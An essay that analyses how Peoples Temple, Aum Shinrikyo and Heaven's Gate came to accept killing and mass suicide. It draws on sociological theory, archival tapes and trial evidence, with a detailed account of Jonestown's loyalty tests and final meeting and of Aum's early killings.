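# How closed groups under charismatic leaders came to accept killing and mass suicide

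## What high-demand groups are and what has to be explained

A high-demand group is one that claims authority over most of a member's life, including time, money, relationships and beliefs. Communes, political sects and monastic orders can all fit the description, but only a handful of such groups have ended in murder or mass suicide.

On 18 November 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana led by the American preacher Jim Jones. Nearly all died from cyanide, some by suicide and others by murder. Earlier that day, residents had shot dead a visiting US congressman, Leo Ryan, and four other people at a nearby airstrip. On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by the guru Shoko Asahara, punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 14 people, one of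 whom died in 2020, and made more than 6,000 ill. In March 1997, 39 members of the American group Heaven's Gate, including its leader Marshall Applewhite, killed themselves in a rented mansion at Rancho Santa Fe, near San Diego. They believed that a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet had come to collect them.

The groups' beginnings look very different. Jones opened his first church in Indianapolis in 1954, and its congregation was racially mixed from the start, according to *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*, an entry in CDAMM, a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements. The church, by then called Peoples Temple, moved to California, where it offered free health checks and childcare. Asahara founded Aum in 1984 on a mixture of Buddhism, Hinduism, Christianity and yoga, and yoga classes helped pay for it, as ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo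 subway gassing* (2025) recounts. Applewhite, a former music professor, met the nurse Bonnie Nettles in a Houston hospital in 1972. Their first advertisement, reprinted in the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline*, announced that the two would physically leave Earth in a spacecraft within months and did not mention anyone dying.

Eleven to twenty-five years passed between each beginning and its end, and what happened in those years has to be explained. Norm escalation is a series of steps by which a group comes to expect or permit conduct it would earlier have refused. In Peoples Temple, meetings for self-criticism turned into meetings for public confession and beatings, and by February 1978 residents were queuing to drink what their leaders told them was poison. A parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria took evidence from hundreds of former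 members and relatives of members of such groups. Its report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), describes the same gradual change in many smaller groups, where no single step looked extreme in isolation. The committee regards the gradualness as a deliberate strategy, but in some groups nobody, including the leader, may have known at the start where the steps would lead.

### Charisma, commitment and the cost of leaving

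Each of the three groups had a leader who made the final decisions. The standard account of that kind of power comes from Weber (1922), who sorted legitimate authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* by why people accept it. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey officials only as far as the rules allow. Under traditional authority, they obey the person whom custom has put in place. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader because they believe he has extraordinary gifts. The gifts need not be real to meet this definition. Weber listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

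This makes charisma less secure than it looks from outside. Followers expect signs, and a leader who goes too long without supplying them, or without bringing his followers any benefit, is likely to lose his hold. He therefore always has a reason to produce new proof. Jones, for example, staged healings with the help of accomplices, according to the historian of religion Catherine Wessinger, whose work CDAMM summarises. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a later study of Weber and his critics, gives followers an even larger role. It treats charismatic authority as a status that comes more from their recognition than from the leader's magnetism. If that is right, describing the leader can provide at most half of an explanation.

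Weber also wrote that such a leader governs without fixed offices, salaries, or a body of rules or precedent. The leader calls disciples and decides each case afresh. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, concludes that a leader bound by neither rules nor tradition answers to nobody, except perhaps God, and can change course without warning. The closest disciples often form a small inner circle that shares the leader's secrets and carries out decisions. Asahara's closest aides were doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities, and the scientists among them made the sarin.

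Ordinary members also stay because of commitment mechanisms, practices that bind them to the group, such as giving up property or confessing in public. Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, compared nineteenth-century American utopian communities that lasted with others that soon failed, and traced commitment to six processes. Sacrifice and investment keep people from leaving, because they have given things up to belong and contributed things they cannot take back. Renunciation of outside ties and communion with fellow members attach people to one another. Mortification, which wears down a member's former sense of self, and surrender to a higher authority attach them to the group's norms. The groups that ended in deaths offer examples. Heaven's Gate members gave up sex, newspapers and old friendships, and Temple members living communally in California handed over their pay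 in return for room and board.

The enduring communities generally used these practices more than the short-lived ones did. But Kanter studied endurance, and the theory does not predict violence. Commitment mechanisms may explain why members are still present when a leader demands killing or suicide, but not why the leader demands it.

Exit cost is what a member loses or risks by leaving. CREST's *How Beliefs May Come and Go* describes it as a combination of investments and sacrifices, which ties it closely to Kanter's first pair of processes. *Exit Cost Analysis*, which argues for keeping a limited meaning of the word "brainwashing", separates external costs from internal ones. Losing a home or a family would be an external cost, and guilt or fear of damnation an internal one. The paper also shifts the question from why people join to why they find it hard to leave. *Religious Exit Costs*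 (2025) notes that research on leaving religion has mostly studied the leavers and their reasons, with little systematic work on the costs themselves. These costs clearly varied between groups. Roughly half of the Heaven's Gate members left when the leaders imposed strict rules in the mid-1970s, while armed guards kept residents from leaving Jonestown on its last day.

### The dispute over the word "cult"

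Newspapers call all three groups cults, but many scholars refuse to. Harvey recounts in *Abuse in New Religious Movements* that sociologists of the 1930s and 1940s used "cult" as a technical term for a type of religious group in tension with society. But Protestant critics had already applied the word to groups they thought heretical, and from the 1960s the public came to use it for a bad or sham religion.

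Barker objects that if "cult" means a group that brainwashes recruits, abuses children and may turn to mass suicide, research cannot discover whether cults do these things, because they are already part of the definition. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, add that people use the word to mean different things, such as a controlling environment, strange beliefs or objectionable politics. Harvey reports that scholars of new religions also worry that the label makes the public see members as lacking agency, and that it has sometimes helped to justify excessive force. Their usual example is the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians, a religious community at Waco, Texas.

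Scholars in the rival field of cultic studies, many of them psychologists and counsellors, want to keep the word because it is negative. They argue that it marks manipulation and coercion, and that it applies equally well to a street gang or a terrorist cell. Thomas and Graham-Hyde partly agree, conceding that the word is useful where it helps survivors of abuse describe what happened to them.

The term "high-demand group" is also disputed. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to "high demand movements", a phrase Dean Kelley used in a 1972 book on the growth of conservative churches. By 1979 anticult campaigners had adopted the term as a more persuasive substitute for "cult", and Laycock argues that it now hides the old prejudice behind an air of expertise. This criticism is fair when writers use the term as a polite synonym for "cult", but it has less force against a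 definition based only on how much a group demands of its members. Such a definition presumes nothing about harm, since it also covers Carmelite convents.

Legislators have also had to decide whether to use the word "cult". Thompson and Doherty (2025), scholars of religion and law, told the Victorian inquiry that its language about "cults" was "empirically invalid". In its final report in July 2026, the committee rejected the word for legislation and policy reform and preferred "coercive high-control group", arguing that the law should address what groups do rather than what they believe.

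### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation of the killings is the leader's character. Jones flew into rages and had become dependent on barbiturates, and on this view his followers were led by a sick man. Another explanation is that people who live apart lose the outside friends whose alarm would have told them that something was wrong. A narrower one is that leaders who censor letters and forbid newspapers can make almost any threat believable. Such control of information is one part of Steven Hassan's model, along with control of behaviour, thought and emotion, and *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2021) examines that model with quantitative evidence. Accumulated commitment may also play a part, since members who have given the group their savings and their best years find one more step easier than admitting that the earlier ones were a mistake. Others stress outside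 pressure from defectors, relatives, reporters and officials, whose actions convince a frightened group that it is under siege. Finally, the beliefs themselves may be enough. If death can elevate the spirit, as Asahara taught, or the body is only a "vehicle", as Heaven's Gate members called it, then killing or suicide may seem reasonable.

These explanations are compatible, and scholars of new religions usually combine them. Harvey describes "interactionist" models, in which features of the group, such as charismatic leadership and some isolation, combine with a hostile reaction from outside. Wessinger explains Jonestown this way, arguing that internal strain and external opposition together had made the group fragile.

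The combination fits some cases better than others. Heaven's Gate faced no external threat, as the World Religions and Spirituality Project points out, so outside pressure cannot be a necessary condition of mass suicide. Geographical isolation describes Jonestown far better than Aum, which ran in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, or Heaven's Gate, whose members designed websites for a living. Any account in which control of information overpowers the mind also has to explain why people left. Heaven's Gate had about 200 members at its peak, and most of the people who ever joined had left before the mass suicide.

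The right explanation also matters for groups that may exist in the future. Some proposals would give very hard problems to a small team of enhanced or emulated humans (an emulated human is a person whose brain a computer reproduces in enough detail to think as they did) and keep the team secluded while it worked. Its members might be fast minds, which get through much more thought than an ordinary person in the same time. Their speed-up factor is the number of days of thought and interaction they have in one ordinary day. At a factor of 1,000, they would experience a period as long as the one between Aum's founding and the subway attack in about four days, and one as long as the whole history of Heaven's Gate in about nine. Outsiders could not follow the team's discussions at that pace, and might learn of a change in its norms only after the change was complete. Whether the team's norms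 would shift at a rate set by the time its members experience, rather than by calendar time, depends on which explanation is correct.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of what we know about life inside these groups comes from people who left or survived, but few of them witnessed the final hours. About 100 residents of Jonestown survived, but only four had escaped the killings at the pavilion, and the rest had been elsewhere. Three members of Heaven's Gate were absent from the group's mass suicide in March 1997. Two later killed themselves in the same way, and the third, Rio DiAngelo, continued to spread the group's message. Survivors also know how events ended, which almost inevitably affects how they remember earlier ones, such as an odd meeting years before.

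Former members who speak in public are also a selected group. Scholars of new religions have long objected that people who left for dull reasons seldom tell their stories. In the Victorian inquiry, 94.9 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire reported psychological harm, but this figure describes only the people who came forward, not high-demand groups in general. Discounting such witnesses also creates problems. Harvey, like Thomas and Graham-Hyde, belongs to a younger generation of scholars who think their field trusted current members too much and neglected those who had left.

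Tapes, letters and farewell videos are free of hindsight, but they stop at the deaths, so nobody can ask the speakers what they meant or whether they believed it. Many of the documents also come from people under supervision. Jonestown's leaders censored outgoing mail, so a cheerful letter home is poor evidence that its writer was happy. Aum's surviving members, by contrast, could answer questions in court, but Japan executed Asahara and twelve disciples in 2018.

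A further problem is that researchers picked these cases for their outcome. Harvey notes that work on violence has concentrated on six internationally known groups, including these three. Inform, a British charity that Barker founded to collect information on minority religions, had files on more than 4,500 religious organisations by 2014, and the vast majority of new religions never turn to violence. Charismatic leaders and a sharp division between "them" and "us" are common among new religions, so finding both in every notorious case does little to explain the violence. The useful comparison is with groups that shared those features and stayed peaceful, but they are less well documented because they attract few reporters and no police investigation.

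Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns people to conditions before anyone knows the result. But a typical laboratory session on obedience or conformity lasts about an hour, and the participants are strangers who have given up nothing to be there and go home afterwards. Peoples Temple had existed for twenty-four years by the time of the deaths at Jonestown, and its members there had given up their wages, their privacy and the upbringing of their children.

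## Peoples Temple in its own tapes and documents

Peoples Temple recorded its meetings, and investigators recovered hundreds of tapes from Jonestown, along with minutes, diaries and letters to Jim Jones. The Jonestown Institute runs a public archive of this material and was still adding documents in 2026. Much of the record is mundane. *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community* (Maaga, 1998) notes that many of the taped meetings include reports on livestock and crops.

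The people who wrote these documents knew who would read them. Adults at Jonestown had to hand in written homework. One question asked what they would do in a "final white night", a last emergency, and more than four hundred answers survive. Many promised to die fighting, kill themselves or take revenge on traitors. Somebody then typed up the answers by name, probably for the leaders. Writing down doubts was risky, although a few residents did it.

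Several people who have interpreted the record have a stake in it. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion, lost two sisters at Jonestown, Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore, who were both close to Jones. Maaga relied heavily on interviews that Jones's son Stephan gave fourteen years after the deaths. He was in Georgetown, Guyana's capital, on the day they happened. Hall (1987), in *Gone From the Promised Land*, warns that journalists took many of their premises from the Concerned Relatives, a group of former members and members' families. The group had fought the Temple for more than a year, and after the deaths its members had strong reasons to deny any responsibility.

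### From Indianapolis to California

Temple members first broke with social norms by rejecting racial segregation. In 1954 Jones preached as a guest at a Pentecostal church in Indianapolis, whose board disliked his bringing black worshippers from his own congregation. Some of the church's white working-class members left with him, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline*. The earliest members had defied respectable opinion and been right, which may have made it easier to dismiss respectable opinion later. Jones also had his followers call him "Father", a practice he borrowed from the Philadelphia preacher Father Divine. Members criticised their own conduct at "corrective fellowship" meetings.

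In 1965 Jones announced a vision of a nuclear attack on Indianapolis and persuaded about 140 people to move with him to Redwood Valley in northern California. Those who disagreed stayed behind and were not punished. Moore's article for the Jonestown Institute, *The Controversies about Peoples Temple and Jonestown* (2014), treats the move as significant because it separated people who believed in Jones's prophetic powers from those who did not. The move had the same effect as evaporative cooling, in which moderates leave a group and the remaining group is more extreme, although nobody has changed their mind.

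In California, hundreds of members "went communal". They gave the Temple their pay, received a small allowance, and shared meals and cramped rooms. Older members signed over their Social Security cheques in return for lifelong care. The Temple demanded the most from members near the top. Most ordinary members lived outside the communal houses and gave up much less.

People close to Jones also came to accept deception. By the early 1970s, Carolyn Layton and others were helping him stage his healings. Maaga explains that they reasoned a newcomer drawn in by a false miracle would stay for the Temple's real work on social justice.

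The self-criticism of the Indianapolis years turned into "catharsis", sessions of public confession and punishment. Jones introduced a wooden board for beatings and supervised the system, but the congregation heard the evidence and voted on guilt and penalties. Edith Roller, a member, described in her diary the 1976 case of a twelve-year-old girl who had insulted a teacher. People at the meeting called for 25 or 50 blows. The girl suggested 35, and Jones said the compromise showed how bright she was. Adults who broke the rules had to box other members. Roller recorded one match in which a young woman knocked out a man accused of sexism, to the crowd's delight.

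Many members accepted this discipline because they thought it kinder than the state's, which might have sent some of the offenders to prison. Moore's article emphasises that the victims were also the perpetrators, since members informed on, confessed to and beat one another. A person who had voted for somebody else's beating could not easily condemn the next one. Still, several members left after an especially brutal beating of a man who had sexually abused a boy. Jeannie Mills, who left and became a prominent opponent, wrote that people at the sessions said what they thought Jones wanted to hear.

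### The first talk of collective death

In 1973 eight young adults, black and white, left the Temple together. In a letter, they accused Jones of promoting untested white newcomers over experienced black members, and asked "where is the black leadership". None of the eight held a senior post, so the Temple could have continued much as before.

According to *Freedom and Loyalty, a Deadly Potion* (Maaga, 1998), Jones responded by raising the idea of mass suicide with his inner circle for the first time. He also portrayed the eight as villains so skilfully that the remaining members became more loyal. He was still using one of them, Jim Cobb, as an enemy five years later, when he wrongly told the people of Jonestown that Cobb was dead and they applauded. The leaders also began to look for a refuge abroad in case former members complained to reporters or officials. So far only a few people had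 talked about mass suicide, but from then on Jones usually threatened collective death when somebody deserted.

In 1976, Jones told the Planning Commission, a body of about 100 leaders, that the wine they had just drunk was poison, and watched how they reacted. This loyalty test demanded more than the earlier discussion had, because members had to decide how to behave when, for all they knew, they were dying. They learned afterwards that Jones had lied, and most of them evidently stayed.

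In February of that year the Temple signed a lease with the government of Guyana for 3,852 acres near the Venezuelan border, and agreed to farm and occupy at least a fifth of the land. Pioneers had been clearing the jungle there since 1974, and the US ambassador, who saw the settlement in 1975, described its atmosphere as "quite relaxed and informal". Only about 50 people lived there at the start of 1977. About 600 more arrived within three months that summer, and by the end of the year 1,000 people were living in housing meant for half that number.

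The hurry had several causes. American tax officials were examining the Temple's business income, and *New West Magazine* was about to publish an exposé based on the accounts of ten former members. Jones was also fighting to keep a small boy, John Victor Stoen. The boy's mother, Grace Stoen, had left the Temple in July 1976, and her husband Tim, the Temple's lawyer, followed in June 1977. They wanted custody, but Jones claimed to be the boy's father and refused to give him up. Tim Stoen became the leading figure in the Concerned Relatives.

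Residents handed over their passports, money and belongings on arrival. Members had often left the Temple in California, where attendance probably never matched the 20,000 members it claimed. In Guyana, wanting to leave became one of the worst offences.

### White nights and loyalty tests

A "white night" was an emergency in which Jones told residents that an attack was imminent. The first probably took place in September 1977, when the Stoens' lawyer came to Guyana to serve court papers on Jones. Men, women and children armed themselves with machetes and farm tools and stood along the edge of the settlement for days, eating and sleeping in shifts. Jones ordered the guards to shoot to kill, then hours later told them only to stop anyone who came. Stephan Jones, one of the guards, told Maaga that "everyone knew it was show". Moore estimates there were about half a dozen white nights before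 the deaths.

White nights were different from loyalty tests, though writers often confuse the two. On a white night, residents talked about dying and said in front of one another that they would kill themselves or their relatives rather than submit. In a loyalty test, they drank something that their leaders told them would kill them. By March 1978 Jones was testing the entire community, including children, according to Deborah Layton Blakey, who helped run the Temple's finances. The World Religions and Spirituality Project, drawing on Blakey, Roller's diary and other accounts, counts at least six such rehearsals in 1978. Jones had discussed the practice with a few confidants in 1973 and tried it on about 100 leaders in 1976 before extending it to everyone.

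The idea of killing children emerged in the same setting. Minutes from December 1977 record that when an official message asked for two children, Jones refused "on the principle that we would rather die", and that he wanted anyone afraid of death to receive counselling. On a tape from 12 April 1978, residents announced that they would kill their children rather than leave them for "the fascists". One mother of a four-year-old admitted in her homework that she did not like to face the thought of killing her child.

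Annie Moore, Jones's nurse, wrote an undated letter that Maaga places in the spring of 1978. Moore had first favoured suicide, then fighting, but returned to suicide because nobody could guarantee that the children would die before the enemy reached them in a battle. She described ensuring their deaths as keeping them safe. She also doubted that most residents would cooperate, and thought that a select group might have to kill the majority without their knowledge. If Maaga's date is right, at least one person close to Jones was considering mass murder, and not only suicide, more than six months before the deaths at Jonestown.

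Some residents objected, mostly in private. In the summer of 1978 Dick Tropp, who wrote most of the Temple's press releases, wrote to Jones that a resident named Lisa Layton felt deceived after a white night. Tropp warned that intelligent people would come to regard these events as an elaborate ritual. He added that people who voted against immediate death were asked questions implying they were cowardly or disloyal. Tish Leroy, an accountant, complained to Jones that residents could not express honest opinions. She wrote that she would say yes for the good of the group, but "my mind will scream 'no' till my dying breath". She also wrote that she would never leave, because she loved what they had built. She and her eighteen-year-old daughter died at Jonestown.

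Blakey did leave, and on 12 May 1978 she swore in a statement at the US embassy that there were plans for a mass suicide and for killing members who would not take part. Jonestown's leaders responded by instructing residents to tell visitors that "we don't believe in suicide".

Open dissent was dangerous for most people. Residents who shirked or stole food went to the "Learning Crew", where they worked more and ate less. Medical staff gave heavy doses of tranquillisers to about half a dozen dissidents, and others spent time in "the box", a sensory deprivation chamber. Jones's family could dissent more freely. When his adopted son Tim mocked his slurred speech over the loudspeakers in the autumn of 1978, nobody punished him, and people began to wonder what life without Jones would be like.

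### What residents could find out

Jones was the settlement's main source of news. He read out reports from Soviet and Eastern Bloc news agencies over the loudspeakers, sometimes for hours into the night, and commented on real, exaggerated or imaginary events in America. He described America as racist, close to fascism and worse than anything residents might dislike about the jungle. Residents were also exhausted. Many worked up to eleven hours a day, six days a week, and then attended evening meetings.

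A committee read outgoing mail and approved only glowing letters. It also censored incoming letters and withheld some. Moore's article points to a financial motive for the censorship as well as a political one. Jonestown depended on about $35,000 a month in Social Security payments and on money raised by supporters in California, and bad news could threaten both. Leaders briefed residents at length before visits and saved meat and green vegetables for meals that visitors would see.

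People in the settlement reported their neighbours' offences and sometimes their own thoughts. Relatives and partners had a special duty to criticise one another at the evening "Peoples Rallies", so a resident who wanted to discuss leaving could not rely even on a husband or sister. The nearest village, Port Kaituma, was six miles away, and the next, Matthews Ridge, was about thirty. Georgetown was 150 miles away, a flight over the jungle or a day by boat.

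These controls did not make everyone believe what Jones told them. Tropp and Leroy knew that the leaders lied, and Stephan Jones, who knew the surrounding jungle well, realised that his father had invented a gunman hiding there. But Leroy could not know how many others were also saying yes against their own judgement. The controls may have affected what residents could safely say to each other more than what they believed.

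### The final meeting

Congressman Leo Ryan arrived on 17 November 1978 with reporters and four of the Concerned Relatives. Jones had wanted to keep Ryan out, but his wife Marceline persuaded him to allow the visit. That evening Ryan told a cheering crowd that Jonestown seemed to be the best thing that had happened to many of them. The next day sixteen residents asked to leave with him. Most belonged to the Parks and Bogue families. The Parkses had followed Jones since Indiana and virtually ran the clinic, and Jim Bogue managed the farm. Eleven other residents had already walked away along a railway line that morning after saying they were going on a picnic.

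Jones called everyone to the central pavilion at about five o'clock. A recorder by his chair made a 44-minute tape of the meeting. The tape is probably authentic. The Jonestown Institute's *Commentary on Q 042* points out that it follows the same order of events as the few eyewitness accounts. But it contains as many as 80 edits, which the Institute's *Transcribing Q042, The Death Tape* attributes to Jones, who could mute his microphone or signal to an accomplice at the recorder. The tape is therefore partly his own version of the meeting.

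*Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*, by Howard, Whicker and two other volunteers, is the fullest transcript. Jones began by saying that a few people had made life impossible with their lies. He said that someone on Ryan's plane was going to shoot the pilot, though he had not planned it himself. Soldiers would then parachute in and torture the children, he said, so it was better for everyone to die first. He asked anyone who disagreed to speak.

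Christine Miller, a black woman of sixty, asked whether it was too late to go to Russia. Residents had been learning Russian for a move to the Soviet Union that many of them expected soon. Jones said that the killing had already started and that the Soviets would not want them now. Miller answered that too few people had left for twelve hundred (the Temple's own inflated figure) to give up their lives over it. She said that the babies deserved to live, that killing themselves would let their enemies defeat them, and that every person had a right to choose their own destiny.

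Jones stayed courteous. He called Miller a good agitator, said he liked her and promised to have someone contact the Russians. Other residents did most to silence her. Lue Ester Lewis demanded to know why Miller did not just leave, and shouted that Miller must be scared to die. Jim McElvane, a former head of security who had arrived only two days before, told Miller that she was alive only because of Jones. When Miller asked Jones to make Lewis sit down, he replied that it was not proper to tell the leader what to do. Miller then asked whether he wanted to see John Victor Stoen die, and the crowd erupted. She protested that people became hostile when she tried to speak, and soon gave up, saying "That's all I've got to say".

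A woman told the meeting that she had once felt as Christine did, but that her heart broke when so many white members left, and that the group might as well end it now. Shortly afterward, Jones announced that Ryan was dead.

Maaga takes Miller's last words as agreement, but they show only that she stopped talking. Some of her earlier words are also uncertain. McGehee, in *Q042 Transcript*, heard her say that she was not ready to die, whereas Howard and colleagues heard her say that she was not afraid to. Other protests may have been lost in the tape's edits. Tim Carter, who survived because the leaders sent him away on an errand, remembers Marceline Jones crying out as the children were dying, but this is not on the tape. Others in the pavilion may have resisted the plan, though Miller is the only person on the recording who argues against it at length.

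### How far the deaths were murder

Of the 909 people who died at Jonestown, 304 were under eighteen. They could not consent, whatever they said or did, so at least a third of the deaths were murders. Some elderly residents were also murdered in their beds. In Georgetown, Sharon Amos heard of the decision and killed her three children, then herself.

The evidence on whether the able-bodied adults died willingly is mixed. Odell Rhodes, who escaped during the deaths, said that most people died "more or less willingly", but he also described nurses forcing a young woman who resisted. Stanley Clayton, another escapee, first reported one person resisting and later several. Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese government's chief pathologist, found marks on many adult bodies that made him doubt these people had died by choice. The counts of such bodies attributed to him range from "at least 70" to 83 of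 the 100 he examined. Better evidence is unlikely to appear, since American officials had the bodies embalmed before the few autopsies took place.

Armed guards surrounded the pavilion, and Blakey's statement in May had warned of plans to kill the unwilling. But the settlement had only about thirty firearms, and the guards died too. Skip Roberts, the Guyanese police officer who investigated the deaths, thought the guards were no longer necessary by the end. *The Last To Die* (Moore, 1985) records his remark that Jones had parents kill their children first, and his question about who would want to live after that. A parent who then chose to die was making a choice, but under conditions that Jones and his helpers had arranged. Josef Dieckman, a researcher who regards all the deaths as murder, argues that residents could decide only whether to kill themselves or be killed by someone else.

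Most adults probably did not think they were in another rehearsal. Miller is unlikely to have argued so hard against a rehearsal, and once the first people died nobody could have mistaken it for one. The earlier rehearsals may still have mattered, because residents had already practised obeying and had heard their neighbours promise to obey.

### Opponents, beliefs and the inner circle

Hall argues that the Temple and its opponents drove each other to extremes, and he rejects the popular view that Jones's madness explains the deaths. In later work that the World Religions and Spirituality Project summarises, he argues that Jonestown would not have become so closed and controlling without the campaign against it.

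The dates from 1977 onwards support him. The first white night followed the arrival of the Stoens' lawyer. In March 1978 a resident, Pam Moton, wrote to Congress that it was "better even to die" than to endure constant harassment. The Concerned Relatives publicised the letter as evidence of danger, and on 11 April they issued a formal accusation of human rights violations. The taped discussion of killing the children took place the next day. What each side did out of fear gave the other more reason to be afraid, and the relatives' campaign eventually brought Ryan to Jonestown.

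But Hall's explanation fits the earlier steps less well. Public beatings were well established in California before there was any organised opposition. The first talk of mass suicide came in 1973, after nothing more than the departure of eight people and about four years before the Concerned Relatives existed. Jones treated departures as attacks long before he had enemies capable of attacking him. Opposition can explain why the last fourteen months went so fast, but the idea of collective death was already present before then.

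The historian of religion David Chidester puts more weight on belief. In Maaga's summary, he argues that people at Jonestown understood killing the children as a "redemptive act" that would save them from growing up as capitalists and enemies of the Temple. Annie Moore's letter, which he did not have access to, closely supports his argument. So does the final tape, on which a man says he would rather see the children lying dead than have their captors raise them to be "dummies".

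Jones also gave the act a respectable name, "revolutionary suicide." Huey Newton of the Black Panther Party had used the term to mean political activism so dangerous that the state would probably kill the activist. Jones changed it to mean killing oneself for the cause. Belief can therefore explain how loving parents might come to see a killing as protection, but it explains less about why the deaths happened when they did. Jones was preaching that he embodied a God called Divine Socialism years before the deaths, and for most of that time his followers were running care homes and canvassing for Democrats. People who held the same beliefs also saw other possible futures. Miller was a committed member when she argued for moving to Russia, and in September 1978 many residents were hopeful again because they had heard that the supposed conspiracy against them was about to be exposed.

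Maaga concludes that by September 1978 a small and mostly female leadership group was running Jonestown, and that Jones could not have organised the deaths without it. Maaga argues that his power declined in the jungle, whereas most writers assume that isolation there made residents more dependent on him. A settlement of a thousand people needed farmers, nurses and carpenters more than a healer, and barbiturates often incapacitated Jones. Carolyn and Annie's father, a minister who visited in May 1978, noticed far less adulation of Jones than in California. Minutes from July mention a new "troika" to share the leadership. On 13 September Jones asked his bank to remove him as a signatory and to give Carolyn Layton power of attorney.

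These leaders were tired and increasingly despairing. The departures of Blakey in May and of Teri Buford, another financial officer, on 27 October had shown them that even trusted colleagues could leave. In Maaga's view, mass suicide appealed to them because it let them escape Jonestown without being disloyal to it. The loss of the Parks and Bogue families then brought the older members from Indiana to the same despair. This account explains the timing better than either rival account, and it explains why an order Jones had so often withdrawn was carried out this time. Moore's view moved in a similar direction. In 1985 she wrote that more than 900 people had died at Jones's bidding. In a later article for the Jonestown Institute, she says that other leaders, including her sisters, put the plan in motion after Jones had won them over to his view of the world.

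Two documents limit Maaga's account. Blakey's sworn statement shows that a plan for mass suicide already existed on the day she left, so her departure cannot have prompted it, although it may have hardened the leaders' resolve. In a letter apparently written to Jones, Annie Moore credits him with the idea that the residents could plan their own deaths, and she ends by promising to do whatever he expects of her. Jones was perhaps too ill by November to organise anything complicated, but he had proposed collective death in 1973, returned to the idea for five years, and proposed it again at the last meeting, to people who by then had the means and the practice to carry it out.

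## Aum Shinrikyo in sermons, trials and interviews

Jim Jones talked about collective death for five years before it happened. In Aum Shinrikyo, two members had already died before Shoko Asahara set out a full teaching on why killing could be a kindness. Scholars disagree about how much of that teaching existed before the deaths, and the answer depends on the dates of his sermons.

Followers recorded many of those sermons. A photocopied manual for senior disciples contains 57 of his lectures. In 2007 an anonymous former leader gave more than a thousand items, mostly cassette tapes, to the Nanzan Institute for Religion and Culture in Japan. Some of the tapes record secret meetings. In an article on this collection, *南山宗教文化研究所所蔵オウム真理教関係未公開資料の意義について*, Watanabe (2009) used the tapes to check a sermon that other scholars knew only from the prosecution's quotations.

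Most of what we know about the crimes comes from disciples who confessed after the police raids of March 1995. They had reasons to cooperate. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who released sarin on the subway, received a life sentence instead of death because he had confessed and helped to explain the crimes. Asahara told the court in 1997 that his disciples were responsible, but he largely refused to work even with his own lawyers, so most of the disciples' statements about what he ordered went unanswered.

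Interviews are better evidence about ordinary members. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed ten former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed victims of the subway attack and then eight current or former members. Ian Reader, a British scholar of Japanese religion, combined interviews with a close reading of Asahara's sermons in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000).

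### From yoga classes to a plan to save the world

Asahara opened a yoga school in the Shibuya district of Tokyo in February 1984, with about fifteen followers. He had just left Agonshu, a new religion that offered release from bad karma, because he found its practice too easy. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that disciples remember him as kind and compassionate, but harsh with anyone who neglected the exercises he thought necessary for their salvation. In 1985 he claimed that he could levitate and that the god Shiva had appointed him to build an ideal society.

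From 1986 some followers became renunciants, who left their families and gave Aum everything they owned. The leaders also expected them to ask their parents for any inheritance early. Total membership rose from 35 in October 1986 to 3,000 in August 1988, when Aum opened a headquarters near Mount Fuji.

*In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) traces how Aum's doctrine changed over these years. In 1987 Asahara was mostly teaching people how to reach enlightenment and "liberation", a state of absolute freedom and happiness. He also warned that a catastrophe was coming and said that Aum could prevent it by producing 30,000 enlightened people before the end of the century. In a 1988 pamphlet, Aum invited readers to help turn Japan into Shambhala, a legendary Buddhist kingdom, starting with villages with their own schools, clinics and weddings.

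Under this plan, the world's survival depended on the number of enlightened people, so a member who slept through meditation was endangering others. Renunciants had given up careers and families expecting to advance quickly, but progress was hard to measure because nobody could say clearly what liberation looked like, and Asahara kept adding stages. Around September 1988, he began beating members who would not practise hard enough, including his wife.

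He already had a justification for this. Aum taught that a person who suffers is working off bad karma, so a senior member who mistreated a junior one was doing the junior a favour. Watanabe (1996) regards this idea as a step towards the later killings. On one of the Nanzan tapes, from January 1987, Asahara gave a milder version, telling his followers that he did not automatically give up his seat on a train to an old person because discomfort might reduce the person's bad karma.

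### The death of Terayuki Majima

Terayuki Majima, a lay member, died during ascetic training at the Fuji headquarters in autumn 1988, probably in late September. Reader's Fair Observer article, *Aum Shinrikyo's Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015), attributes his death to heart failure during a cold-water exercise common in Japanese ascetic traditions. But according to a lawyer's account published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), Majima began to cry out and behave strangely, and others in the hall drowned him by throwing water over him. Lifton puts "accidental" in quotation marks in a passage that Apologetics Index reproduces. Prosecutors never charged anyone with the death.

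The leaders burned the body on a ritual fire altar and disposed of the ashes in a lake. Reader explains that they feared news of the death would make Asahara look like a danger to his disciples, help Aum's critics and endanger its planned application for legal status as a religious organisation. That status brings tax exemptions and legal protection.

Reporting the death would have caused a scandal and perhaps led to a charge of negligence. By hiding it, the leaders committed a crime and turned everyone who had helped them into a possible informer. One of them, the renunciant Shuji Taguchi, lost faith in Asahara and wanted to leave. According to Watanabe's 2009 article, he reportedly said he would go even if he had to kill the guru. The leaders locked him in a shipping container, and members killed him there in February 1989. The murder took place between two visits by Tokyo government officials,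 who inspected Aum for its application on 17 January and returned on 21 February.

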